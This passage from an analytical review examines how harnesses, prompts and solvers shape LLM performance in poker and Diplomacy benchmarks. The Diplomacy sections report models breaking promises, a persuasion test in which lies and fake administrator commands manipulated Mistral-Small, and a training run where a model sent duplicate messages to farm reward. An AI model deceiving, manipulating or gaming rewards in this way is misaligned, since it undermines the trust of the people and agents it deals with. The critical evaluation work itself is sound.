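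The bluff was also the first option on the list, so a program that always takes the first option would have chosen the same kind of action on all three postflop streets. One hand can't show how often this happens. It would be useful to know how often the list had only one entry, and how often the model chose an option other than the first, over all 5,000 hands.

### What each model adds to the rules

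Li and colleagues ran the harness without a model, using code that took the first viable action every time. This harness-only baseline lost 132 ± 19 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 57 ± 21 mbb/hand.

To find what a model adds, subtract the rules-only result from the combined result. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so GPT-5.5 adds

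(−57) − (−132) = 75, with a standard error of √(21² + 19²) ≈ 28.

| mbb/hand | Model alone | Model with rules | Gain over model alone | Gain over rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 75 ± 33 | 75 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 124 ± 53 | 52 ± 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 83 ± 70 | 45 ± 67 |

Only GPT-5.5's contribution is clearly above zero, at 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and 0.7 for Opus 4.7. All three are positive, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Claude models added nothing. But the headline 49% to 61% reduction in losses compares each model using PokerSkill with the same model without it, and the rules alone also lost less than either Claude model alone.

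The two papers give different error margins for the same runs. Provost and colleagues' main results list a margin of ±86 mbb/hand for Claude Opus 4.6, while Li and colleagues quote the run with ±44. The first is 1.96 times the second, the usual factor for turning a standard error into a 95% interval, and Provost and colleagues' appendix lists 43.9. Their main table seems to mix the two measures, since GPT-5.3's margin is the same there as in the appendix. Li and colleagues label their own margins as standard errors under the results but as 95% intervals in an appendix. They are probably standard errors, since the figures copied from Provost and colleagues are. If the margins for the new runs are 95% intervals instead, Opus 4.6's gain of 52 ± 35 would also be distinguishable from zero.

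In either case, Opus 4.7's margin of error with the rules is oddly large, at three times GPT-5.5's. That would normally mean Opus 4.7 played about a ninth as many hands, but Li and colleagues report at least 5,000 hands for every run. Their appendix also gives an overall PokerSkill result of −61 ± 66 that is not in the main results. Some of these numbers may come from an earlier, smaller test.

The 75 also calls for caution because, as Li and colleagues explain, the harness doesn't rank the viable actions, so the first is not necessarily the best. Always choosing it may waste part of the rulebook, for example by bluffing every time a bluff heads the list. A random choice from the list, or a few more lines of code to mix bluffs with checks, might lose less than 132. In that case, more of the result would be due to the rules and less to GPT-5.5. Testing a small language model in the same harness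 would also help show whether choosing from the list requires poker skill or only the ability to understand the prompt.

The baseline also casts doubt on two of the paper's claims. Li and colleagues write that the rules alone do not make a strong strategy, and they present it as an achievement that their agents lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot does. Slumbot, a former champion among poker programs, lost 194 ± 41. The rules with no model lost 132, so by this measure they look stronger than Slumbot too. The comparison is indirect, and the 62-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors if all the margins are standard errors. But if losing less than Slumbot is a sign of strength, the rules account for some of the agents' strength.

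GPT-5.5 probably contributes most where the list is longest and in choosing bet sizes. The remaining errors are consistent with this. Li and colleagues looked through hands with large losses and found three patterns. In one, the model was right to bet but chose a poor size. The other two come from the rules, which misclassify borderline hands and treat each betting round separately, so a hand can use up its budget on the turn and have too little left to call a raise on the river. The inspection was informal and gave no counts, but it suggests that better rules could improve the score without any change to the model.

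### Is PokerSkill free of solvers?

The paper's title describes expert-level poker "without Training or Solvers". Li and colleagues define this narrowly to mean that "no equilibrium solver is invoked at inference time", that is, while the agent is playing. The claim is true in that sense, because the harness doesn't search through future moves and nobody retrained the models.

But solvers contributed a good deal before play began. For each of the 12 situations before the flop, the P2 tables state how often to raise, call or fold each hand. The expert players among the authors wrote these tables from their knowledge of equilibrium play, and Li and colleagues note that solvers produce precise tables of this kind. Using such a table is much like using an opening book in chess, where the player benefits from an engine's analysis without running the engine during the game. Every hand starts before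 the flop, so the agent has this help at the start of every hand it plays.

The tables also correct a weakness that Provost and colleagues had already found in bare models, which raise and re-raise with the wrong hands and in the wrong proportions. The share of PokerSkill's improvement that comes from these tables is unknown, but an ablation that removed only P2 would measure it directly. The result would also affect Li and colleagues' repeated comparison of PokerSkill with systems that needed millions of hours of computation. If the opening tables account for much of the improvement, PokerSkill has avoided the computation of running a solver partly by using what people have already learned from one.

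### Did the rules bring out knowledge the model already had?

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to PokerSkill's ability to "unearth" latent skill, arguing that language models already contain a great deal of poker knowledge but fail to apply the right idea at the right moment. This is plausible, since a model that can explain pot odds in an essay may still fail to use them in a hand. Provost and colleagues' examples show that models can also misread their cards, an error that occurs before any strategy is applied. PokerSkill prints the class of the hand in every prompt, which should prevent many of those misreadings.

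The experiment doesn't test this explanation, however, because the harness supplies the knowledge as well as the reminder to use it. The prompt contains opening frequencies, numerical budgets, an interpretation of the opponent's betting and a short list of actions. A model with no poker knowledge that followed instructions carefully might improve just as much. The harness-only baseline had no latent knowledge, and it matched GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how much the expert system and the model's judgement each contributed.

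A prompt that gave only the hand class and a reminder to consider the board, the pot odds and the opponent's betting could provide better evidence, because any improvement in strategy would have to draw on the model's own knowledge. An evaluator could also introduce deliberate errors by raising the attack budget of some weak hands, remove the instruction to obey it, and check whether the model's responses dispute the raised budgets.

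The rulebook already contains an accidental test, because it gives two conflicting ratios for bluffing. For a pot-sized bet on the river, its general principles recommend the standard ratio of two good hands for every bluff. Its river advice gives the share of bluffs as bet/(pot + bet), which for the same bet is one half, or one good hand for every bluff. A model that keeps to the correct ratio may be using its own knowledge, although it may just have followed the first rule.

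### ToolPoker and the missing solver run

ToolPoker helps the model more directly, by letting it query a solver. Lin, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to do this in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (ICLR 2026). On each turn, the model writes a query with its cards, the shared cards, the bets and the legal actions. The tool returns the solver's action, the hand's equity and the hands each player is likely to hold. The model then explains the situation and gives its final action. The tool therefore supplies both a recommendation and the derived facts that support it.

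In training, the model first imitated about 5,000 worked examples that included calls to the tool. It then practised on 400,000 game states, with a reward of +1 when its final action matched the solver's and −1 otherwise. Smaller rewards encouraged the right format and successful tool calls.

Lin and colleagues tested the result on two games simpler than no-limit hold'em. Leduc Hold'em has a six-card deck, one private card per player and one shared card. Limit Texas Hold'em uses the full deck but fixes the size of every bet. The opponents were three programs that had learned by trial and error (NFSP, DQN and DMC) and one solver-type program, CFR+ in Leduc and DeepCFR in Limit.

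| Chips won over 100 games | NFSP | DQN | DMC | Solver-type program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc: original model | −57.5 | −93.0 | −73.0 | −68.5 | −73.0 |
| Leduc: ToolPoker | +11.5 | +18.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +6.8 |
| Limit: original model | −53.5 | −188.0 | −144.0 | −101.0 | −121.6 |
| Limit: ToolPoker | +60.5 | +63.0 | +61.5 | −5.0 | +45.0 |

The improvement over the original model is large. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because each pairing lasted only 100 games and Lin and colleagues give no error margins. If a typical game of Leduc moves four chips between the players, luck gives a 100-game total a standard deviation of about 40 chips. Each pair replayed the same 50 deals with the seats swapped, which removes some of that luck, but results such as +11.5 and −3.0 are still hard to distinguish from zero.

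Letting the solver play the same games directly would show what the language model contributes. If the solver averaged +10 chips in Leduc, ToolPoker's +6.8 would mean that adding the language model had lowered the result by about three chips. If the solver averaged zero, the model might have added something. Lin and colleagues report no such run against NFSP, DQN and DMC, although it should have taken little extra work, since they had already used a trained solver to produce their training data. PokerSkill's harness-only baseline was imperfect, but it made this kind of comparison possible.

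A near-equilibrium player should break even against an equally good one over many games with alternating seats. ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ and 5 to DeepCFR, both solver-type programs. This is about what one would expect if it passed on a solver's moves with a few mistakes, or if it copied them faithfully and had slightly bad luck. Lin and colleagues' error analysis favours the first explanation. The model sometimes described the game incorrectly in its query, and sometimes received the solver's action but chose a different one.

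The training data may have encouraged both faults. In the example tool call that Lin and colleagues print, each player's contribution to the pot is 10 chips in the text but 6 in the query. The final answer is to call, though the query lists only raising, folding and checking as legal. These may be slips in preparing the example for print. But if similar errors run through the 5,000 worked examples, the model would have learned some of its later mistakes from them.

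In an ablation, Lin and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action. The model's results in Leduc fell to −58.5 against NFSP, −72.0 against DMC and −54.5 against CFR+, close to the original model's results, even though the tool was still available. Removing the reward for a correct format or for successful tool calls had little effect. So access to a solver was not enough, and the model had to learn to follow it. That is an accomplishment for a small model, but the skill is in operating the tool. A departure from the solver's action that would win more from a weak opponent also earns −1, the same as a blunder, so the reward gives the model no reason to play better than the solver.

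ToolPoker's scores are reasonable evidence about a system made of a language model and a solver. They are weaker evidence about the model's own poker than the scores in the thesis on equity figures, where the model still had to turn the odds into a decision. Lin and colleagues are open about the solver's role and regard it as the point of the design. The difference between ToolPoker's +45.0 and a bare model's −121.6 therefore does not show an improvement in the model's strategic ability.

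### What the reasoning scores measure

Lin and colleagues also wanted the model to reason like a professional, so they scored its explanations as well as its winnings. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each explanation relied on game-theoretic principles rather than rough intuition, whether its facts were right, and whether its final action followed from the reasoning, giving 0 to 2 points for each. In Leduc, ToolPoker scored 1.96, 1.95 and 1.91. If those scores measured understanding, they would largely counter the objection that the model just copies a solver.

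Results from an earlier version of the model give a reason for doubt. Before building ToolPoker, Lin and colleagues trained the same base model on solver-approved play and expert-style explanations but gave it no tool during the games. Its explanations in Leduc scored 1.93 for principled reasoning and 1.86 for consistency, nearly as high as ToolPoker's, but it lost to all four programs, by about 45 chips on average. In one printed example, it held a queen when the shared card was a king, and wrote that the equilibrium strategy was to call with probability 1, even though calling was not a legal action.

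The tool changed the factual accuracy score most, raising it from 1.06 to 1.95, which is unsurprising because the tool supplies many of the facts. The judge checks claims about hand strength, equity and the opponent's likely hands against figures from external poker software, and ToolPoker receives the same kinds of figures before it writes its explanation. A high score therefore shows that the model can report these figures accurately, which many models fail to do, but not that it could have estimated them itself.

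The training examples also shaped the explanations to suit the scoring. Another language model wrote the example explanations after seeing the solver's action, the equities and the likely hands, so it was justifying a decision already made. Lin and colleagues then used their three measures to filter out poor examples, so a model that imitates the rest will do well on those measures. To check the judge, they gave it 20 professional-style explanations that they had curated with GPT-5, and all 20 received full marks. A second judge, GPT-5, gave ToolPoker's explanations scores similar to the first judge's. These checks show that the judges recognise the intended style and agree with each other, but not whether the explanations influenced the actions.

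Lin and colleagues infer that the model had learned the strategic framework and needed the solver mainly for exact numbers. When a version trained only on the worked examples had intermittent access to the solver, its factual accuracy fell first, while its scores for principled reasoning and consistency stayed fairly high. But the tool-free model that lost 45 chips a match also scored highly for principled reasoning, so the same result could reflect a well-learned style.

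A direct test would give the model a wrong answer. For example, the tool could recommend folding a very strong hand while reporting the correct equity. A model that reasons about the hand should detect the conflict and keep playing, whereas one that has learned to justify the solver's output would fold and give a game-theoretic argument for folding.

### Making the model write the poker program

In Husky Hold'em Bench, code also plays the game, but the model has to write the code. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, ask each model to build a poker bot, which then plays in a six-player round-robin tournament. According to the project's repository, *huskyholdem bench*, the bots are Python programs that each model refines over five rounds using performance feedback. A bot's final score is the money it wins or loses. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. In general, the stronger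 models wrote balanced or aggressive bots, while the weaker ones wrote more defensive bots.

The model deserves most of the credit for the rules in a Husky bot. If the bot contains opening tables, an equity calculator or a system of betting budgets, the model chose to include them and had to make them work. The harness organises the rounds of revision and reports the results, which can help the model correct mistakes it would never have noticed in the code, but it doesn't specify which hands to play.

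However, the benchmark measures a different ability from playing a hand. A bot's author must foresee situations and write reliable software, so a good poker player who programs badly could finish last. The ranking also compares the models' bots only with each other. Claude 4 Sonnet's bot won the most money, but that doesn't show whether any of the bots could have beaten Slumbot, or even PokerSkill's rules.

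Playing the bots against GTO Wizard AI would put them on the same scale as the other agents and would be a good test of the claim that PokerSkill brings out latent knowledge. GPT-5.5 could write its own opening tables, hand classes and budgets without seeing the experts' version, and ordinary code could play by them without calling a model. If that program lost about 132 mbb/hand, as the experts' rules did, there would be good reason to think the model already had the knowledge in the rulebook. A much larger loss would be harder to interpret, because poor programming could cause it as easily as poor strategy.

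## Diplomacy: planning engines and prepared game descriptions

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn starts with negotiation, mostly in private, and no promise is binding. Players then write one order for each of their units, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side takes a contested province. There are no dice, so an unsupported attacker can't dislodge an unsupported defender, and attackers often need support from another player.

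This rule makes Diplomacy a test of both planning and negotiation. A player has to find a set of orders that would work, then persuade another player with different interests to carry out part of it. But a win doesn't show which skill produced it. A harness can supply the plan, as a solver does in poker, and leave only the negotiation to the language model. It can also leave every decision to the model but describe the game in a way that makes some moves easier to find.

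### How Cicero chose its moves and wrote its messages

Meta's Cicero uses a planning engine to pick its orders and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write its messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Both components draw on records of 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which include the players' messages.

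The engine first predicts what the other players will do. A model that imitates human play reads the board and Cicero's conversation with a player, and gives a probability to each set of orders that player might submit. Because people break promises, the engine then shifts these probabilities towards whatever would benefit the player. It assumes that player i chooses a strategy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

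where uᵢ is the player's expected result given everyone else's strategies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the prediction from human play, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction. The number λ sets the balance between the two. At each step of the calculation, the probability of an action a is proportional to τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected value.

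Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives England an 80% chance of withdrawing and a 20% chance of attacking, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. The predicted chance of an attack is 22% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and 65% with λ = 0.05. The engine repeats this for all the players, revising each prediction in light of the others. It then chooses the orders that do best for Cicero against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation. Its estimates of each position's value come from games the program played against itself.

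Those orders then control what the language model writes. During training, each message came with the orders that its sender and recipient seemed to intend, so the model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. In play, the engine supplies the plan, which combines Cicero's own intended orders with whichever reasonably likely orders for the recipient would help Cicero most. If the plan has the recipient helping Cicero into Bulgaria, the model may write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Bakhtin and colleagues write that this control "relieved the dialogue model of most of the responsibility" for learning which moves were legal and good.

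Cicero also filters each message before sending it. A set of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter rejects messages that contradict the plan. A third estimates how a message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects it if the change would hurt Cicero, for instance by warning a neighbour of an attack. Experts preferred the messages that passed this third filter to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

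Even before filtering, the quality of the messages depended heavily on what the language model received. Experts rated messages for 126 game situations.

| What the language model received | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Also the state of the game | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Also the planned orders | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

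The engine's plan was a recommendation for the language model's messages, but it determined the moves. The conversation could still affect the moves because the engine used other players' messages in its predictions. In one example, Cicero proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, the engine put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85% and pulled back its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, the engine predicted an attack and kept its defences in place.

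Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players didn't know an AI was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents; seven equally good players would average 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero exchanged messages in all 40 games, so the result doesn't show how well the engine would have done without them. Bakhtin and colleagues credit the combination of engine and messages, but some press coverage credited the messages. The Washington Post called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery".

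### Did Cicero win through tactics or persuasion?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, quote that verdict and test it. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Those three had full language in 60 games, could send only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. Messages about game actions were the most effective, but after 14 movement turns they had added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

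This is good evidence that talking made little difference among copies of Cicero. It doesn't rule out a useful effect, since 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of the 4.9 an average player would hold. Copies of Cicero also share a planning engine, so each can already predict much of what the others will do, whereas people may need to talk to coordinate.

The second experiment put people and copies of Cicero in the same 24 games, with Cicero filling 99 of the 168 seats. Cicero won 20 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. It was therefore very probably the better player, but some of its lead in wins came from filling more seats. Its advantage also varied by country. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria,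 compared with 1.0 for people, but 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked each person to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and recorded the engine's plans for Cicero. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested and that wasn't in the recipient's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Both made an attempt in about 8% of their messages. The program that identified successful persuasion was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and found 72% of the actual successes.

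Cicero was probably less persuasive than people in these games, but its wording may not be the only reason. The players knew that an AI was present and became fairly good at spotting it. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people, and may have discounted its suggestions for the same reason. The planning engine may also have lowered Cicero's measured persuasiveness. It is designed to propose orders that the recipient is already likely to give, and a proposal that matches the recipient's plan can't count as persuasion, even if it is useful as confirmation.

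The two experiments make it likely that planning accounts for most of Cicero's strength. But neither had a silent Cicero play against people who could talk to each other, which would be the most direct comparison and the harness-only baseline for this system. A silent player can't arrange support or calm a nervous neighbour, so it might do much worse among people than among its own copies.

Cicero's honesty also came largely from its design. The detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were real. Bakhtin and colleagues had Cicero write its messages from the orders it intended to play, partly to make it honest. The language model could presumably have written equally fluent lies if the engine had given it a false plan.

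### What the AI Diplomacy harness tells the model

Cicero needed a specially trained language model. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, AI Diplomacy, that lets ordinary language models play without extra training, including 24-billion-parameter models that can run on a home computer. The harness has no planning engine, so the model chooses every order and writes every message.

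The first version of the harness gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. According to Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), an account by one of the developers, the models acted at random and often broke the rules. The team rebuilt the description in plain text after a team member asked whether a person could play from it. Without such a description, the game may mostly test whether a model can read long tables of data.

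The printed prompts show what the new description contains.

| What the prompt contains | Kind of help | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Units, supply centres, past orders, messages | Raw state in readable form | Find what matters |
| Legal moves, and supports among the player's own units | Derived facts | Choose a combination that works |
| Neighbouring provinces and the units in them | Map details in readable form | Judge who might attack |
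| Nearest foreign units, with the shortest route to each | Derived facts | Decide whether they are a threat |
| Nearest supply centres the player doesn't control, with routes | Derived facts that suggest targets | Decide which to attack, and when |
| Units that could support each move, including other players' units | Derived facts | Decide whom to ask, and persuade them |
| Diary, goals, and a rating of each player from enemy to ally | The model's own notes, in a fixed format | Write and use them |
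| "Expand aggressively" and advice against holding | General recommendation | Apply it to the position |

The harness gives the model the distance to an enemy army, but not the chance that the army will attack or whether two neighbours together could overpower a defender. It provides no privileged information and doesn't evaluate moves, so the model still has to do most of the planning.

The list of possible supporters shows the model whose help would be useful, which is part of the work of diplomacy. For a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, the printed example shows that a Turkish fleet could support a move into the Black Sea and that the army in Budapest could support a move to Rumania. The model only has to find out whether those players would agree and what they would want in return.

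The list of legal orders leaves out supports for other players' units. The prompt includes an instruction to work those out from the map. This makes it harder for the model to support an ally's units than its own, although the game is supposed to test cooperation.

Some of the derived facts may also be wrong. The example for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't on the standard board. It also gives a route to Vienna through Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. The version Duffy and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 drops the Vienna route but still lists Tyrolia as a supply centre. These may be slips in preparing the figure. If the real prompts contain similar errors, a model that relies on the derived facts will sometimes plan worse than one that checks them against the map.

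### What the benchmark score measures

For their benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The games ran until 1925 at the latest, and the score was

years survived + supply centres + (for a winner) years remaining.

The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and its appendix lists scores for 12. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 ± 3.1, followed by the Chinese model Kimi-K2 with 40.6 ± 3.7. Google's small Gemma-3-12b came last with 29.4 ± 1.0. The scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, so they moderately track general ability.

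Survival makes up much of the score. The published results imply that years are counted from 1900, so a France that survives until 1925 would get 25 points before counting any territory. If it kept only its three starting centres, it would score 28, barely below Gemma's result. A program that orders every unit to hold would be a simple harness-only baseline, but Duffy and colleagues don't report one. A France played this way might be eliminated early, but it might also survive against six often passive opponents, in which case the lowest-ranked models would have added almost nothing to the baseline score.

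The benchmark can also run without messages, which gives a rough measure of what negotiation contributes. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when players could talk. Duffy and colleagues had suggested that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its friends. But the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two gaps. The difference between the gaps, 2.45 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.8, so the experiment is compatible with the explanation but hardly supports it.

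### How rewriting the advice changed play

In early tests, many models ordered most of their units to hold. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to make play more aggressive and tracked the orders of Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | Main change | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Ranks actions, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
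| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", a required target for captures, more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

With version 3, Devstral-Small also won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so the rewrite very probably helped. The baseline result therefore greatly underestimated how well the model could play with the rewrite.

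The model's contribution to the improvement is less clear. The advice in version 3 is false as a general statement about Diplomacy, where a unit often has to hold to protect a centre. It may work well against opponents that rarely attack, and the researchers who wrote the prompt had studied many games and knew how passive these models were. A model that becomes more aggressive after reading the advice shows only that it can follow it. To show opponent modelling, the model would have to discover during play that its opponents were passive and become more aggressive in response.

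Version 3 also changed several things at once. The required target makes the model plan a capture before it writes any orders, and the extra examples teach the notation. Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18%, which suggests that some of the gain came from fewer mistakes rather than greater boldness. The harness also enters a hold when a model still hasn't produced a usable order after a retry. Between 6% and 14% of orders in the benchmark were invalid. If the published shares include these substituted holds, a model that tries to attack but can't write the orders correctly will look cautious.

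The full benchmark used only the baseline prompts, which Duffy and colleagues describe as having minimal instruction to avoid biasing the models. Even those prompts include advice to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. Running all the models with both the baseline and version 3 would show whether the ranking depends on the advice. Weak models might catch up when instructed to attack, or strong ones might make better use of the same instruction.

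A later experiment suggests that advice in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B on a version of the harness that provides the legal orders, diary and rules through tools. They identified behaviours that changed during training, then added ten of them, such as building coalitions and exchanging favours, to the prompt of a copy that had not received this training. The copy's average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. In Duffy and colleagues' table, a gain of that size would lift Qwen3 from seventh place to second.

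The evidence for this gain is weaker than Yan and colleagues report. They played ten games with each prompt and give p = 0.006. That value fits their averages and standard deviations only if each group had 20 games. With ten games per group, p is about 0.06. The prompt also added all ten behaviours at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

The training runs also show how easily skill with the interface can be mistaken for strategic skill. In one run that stopped improving, the model had never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, the reward included 0.02 points per message, so 50 messages earned as much as capturing a supply centre. The model began to send duplicate messages and later wrote duplicate diary entries, although the diary entries earned nothing. Anyone who used message counts to measure diplomatic effort would have concluded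 that the model was negotiating more.

### Replaying a single moment

Full games of Diplomacy use many tokens and vary a great deal, so Duffy and colleagues tested many changes with what they call critical state analysis. They save the position at one moment of a game, replay only that phase between 30 and 120 times under each condition, and compare the results. Every replay starts from the same position, so chance differences earlier in the game can't obscure the effect of a change. The method uses about 1/80 of the tokens needed for the same number of full games.

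They used it to find out why Devstral-Small's orders so often failed. Three changes helped, and worked best together: repeating the legal moves in a short list, explaining support orders with 12 examples, and removing the history of past orders. The examples mostly improved ordinary moves, though, and had little effect on the success of support orders. Removing the history helped because earlier orders tended to influence the models. But the history is also evidence of who has kept their word, so removing it may make orders more accurate while making it harder to judge other players.

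An order can succeed without being good, as when an army moves into an empty, useless province. Critical state analysis can measure whether a change produces more valid or more aggressive orders in a given position. Testing whether those orders win games, and whether the effect appears in other positions, requires full games or at least a varied sample of saved positions.

Replays can also miss effects that build up over time. Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran a seven-player variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing every state. Only the prompt for the weakest state, Han, changed between conditions. Some versions added an I Ching text or a Tarot reading for Han to reflect on before giving orders. Han never won, but the usual winner differed between conditions. Yan won 7 of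 11 games with an ordinary prompt, while Qin won 5 of 10 with Tarot and none of 10 with the I Ching. In isolated decisions without memory, the readings did not significantly change how often Han chose to hold.

Chan concludes that memory and interaction between the players amplified a small disturbance. That is possible, but each condition was a single campaign in which the players carried lessons from one game to the next. Chan's test for the difference in winners (p ≈ 0.001) treats the ten games of a campaign as independent, even though an accident in the first could have influenced all the later ones. Several separate campaigns per condition would show whether the readings mattered. Replaying single decisions without memory could not have detected an effect that works through memory.

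### Aggression, honesty and planning under a different prompt

A new prompt cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders by more than half, so that share is not a fixed trait of a model. Larger models can hold often too. With Chan's ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 held with 44.3% of Han's orders, although that may have been sensible for the weakest state on the map. Duffy and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to measure aggression in messages, and found that Qwen3 grew more aggressive during the game while Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small stayed calm. These models had the same instructions, so the differences are real under that prompt, but nobody has reported whether they persist under another.

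Duffy and colleagues also conclude that Kimi-K2 adapts to its opponents, bullying weak ones and giving in to strong ones. But in their two detailed examples, Kimi-K2's own position changed along with the opponent. It played a powerful France in one and a threatened Turkey in the other, and a threatened player has good reasons to be polite. Critical state analysis would be well suited to testing the conclusion by swapping the opponents while keeping the position fixed.

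Conclusions about honesty have the weakest support. GPT-4o identified the promises in each model's messages and judged whether the model kept them in its next orders. It judged that Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The check on this method compared GPT-4o's judgements at three randomness settings, so it measured GPT-4o's consistency, not whether people would agree with its judgements.

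The kinds of promises the four models broke suggest an explanation other than dishonesty. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues infer that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of their promises and broke the ones that would limit them most. But a player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires a precise order that the harness leaves off its list of legal orders. When an order fails, the harness substitutes a hold, which keeps a neutrality promise but breaks a support promise, so an honest model that often got its orders wrong would show a similar pattern.

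Adding supports for other players' units to the list would test this explanation. If the rate of broken support promises then fell sharply, much of the apparent betrayal was a failure to write the order. The model's private diary could also help separate mistakes from deception, since the harness prompts the model to record which agreements it intends to keep. A broken promise is probably a mistake if the model wrote that it intended to keep it, and is much better evidence of deception if the model wrote that it planned to break it.

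These results also weaken the claim in the subtitle of Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Of the four models, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest rate of broken promises and Kimi-K2 the highest, yet Gemini-2.5-Flash's benchmark score was only 1.1 points lower. In a separate experiment on persuasion, the prompt specified which of six methods, including lying, the model playing Turkey should use. Lies improved another player's rating of Turkey in 11% of cases, and fake administrator commands did so in 31%. This shows that Mistral-Small, which played all the other powers, is easy to manipulate, but it is no evidence that the persuading models would have chosen to lie.

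Conclusions about planning are somewhat better supported when the harness has already supplied the relevant facts. All the models had the list of legal moves, but most gave more invalid orders as their armies grew, while o3's invalid orders hardly increased. This suggests a real difference in how well the models handle complicated positions. Devstral-Small's nine wins also show that it can carry out a successful attack once something prompts it to try.

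Whether holding back is a weakness depends on the rules. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the game so that players must balance conquest against spending on their own people's welfare. Its harness also uses language models without extra training. The best models achieved high welfare for the players as a group, but other players could exploit them. In that game, a model that rarely attacks may be cooperating well, whereas the prompt in AI Diplomacy describes the same behaviour as a waste. Running one model in both games, with the advice about aggression removed, would help show whether it holds back because the rules reward peace or does so whatever the rules are.

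## Minecraft: programming interfaces, recipes and skill libraries

Minecraft is a video game set in a huge, randomly generated world of cubic blocks. Players dig up blocks, turn them into tools and other items, and use better tools to dig up rarer blocks. A command from the model in chess is a single move, but one command in Minecraft can set off minutes of play, during which ordinary code finds a target, plans a route and selects which blocks to dig through. The harness can therefore do strategic work after the model has made its choice as well as before.

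The usual test is to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing. Mining diamond ore takes an iron pickaxe, which the player can make only after making a series of simpler tools.

| Item | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks and 2 sticks |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones (mined with a wooden pickaxe) and 2 sticks |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestones |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots (smelted from ore mined with a stone pickaxe) and 2 sticks |

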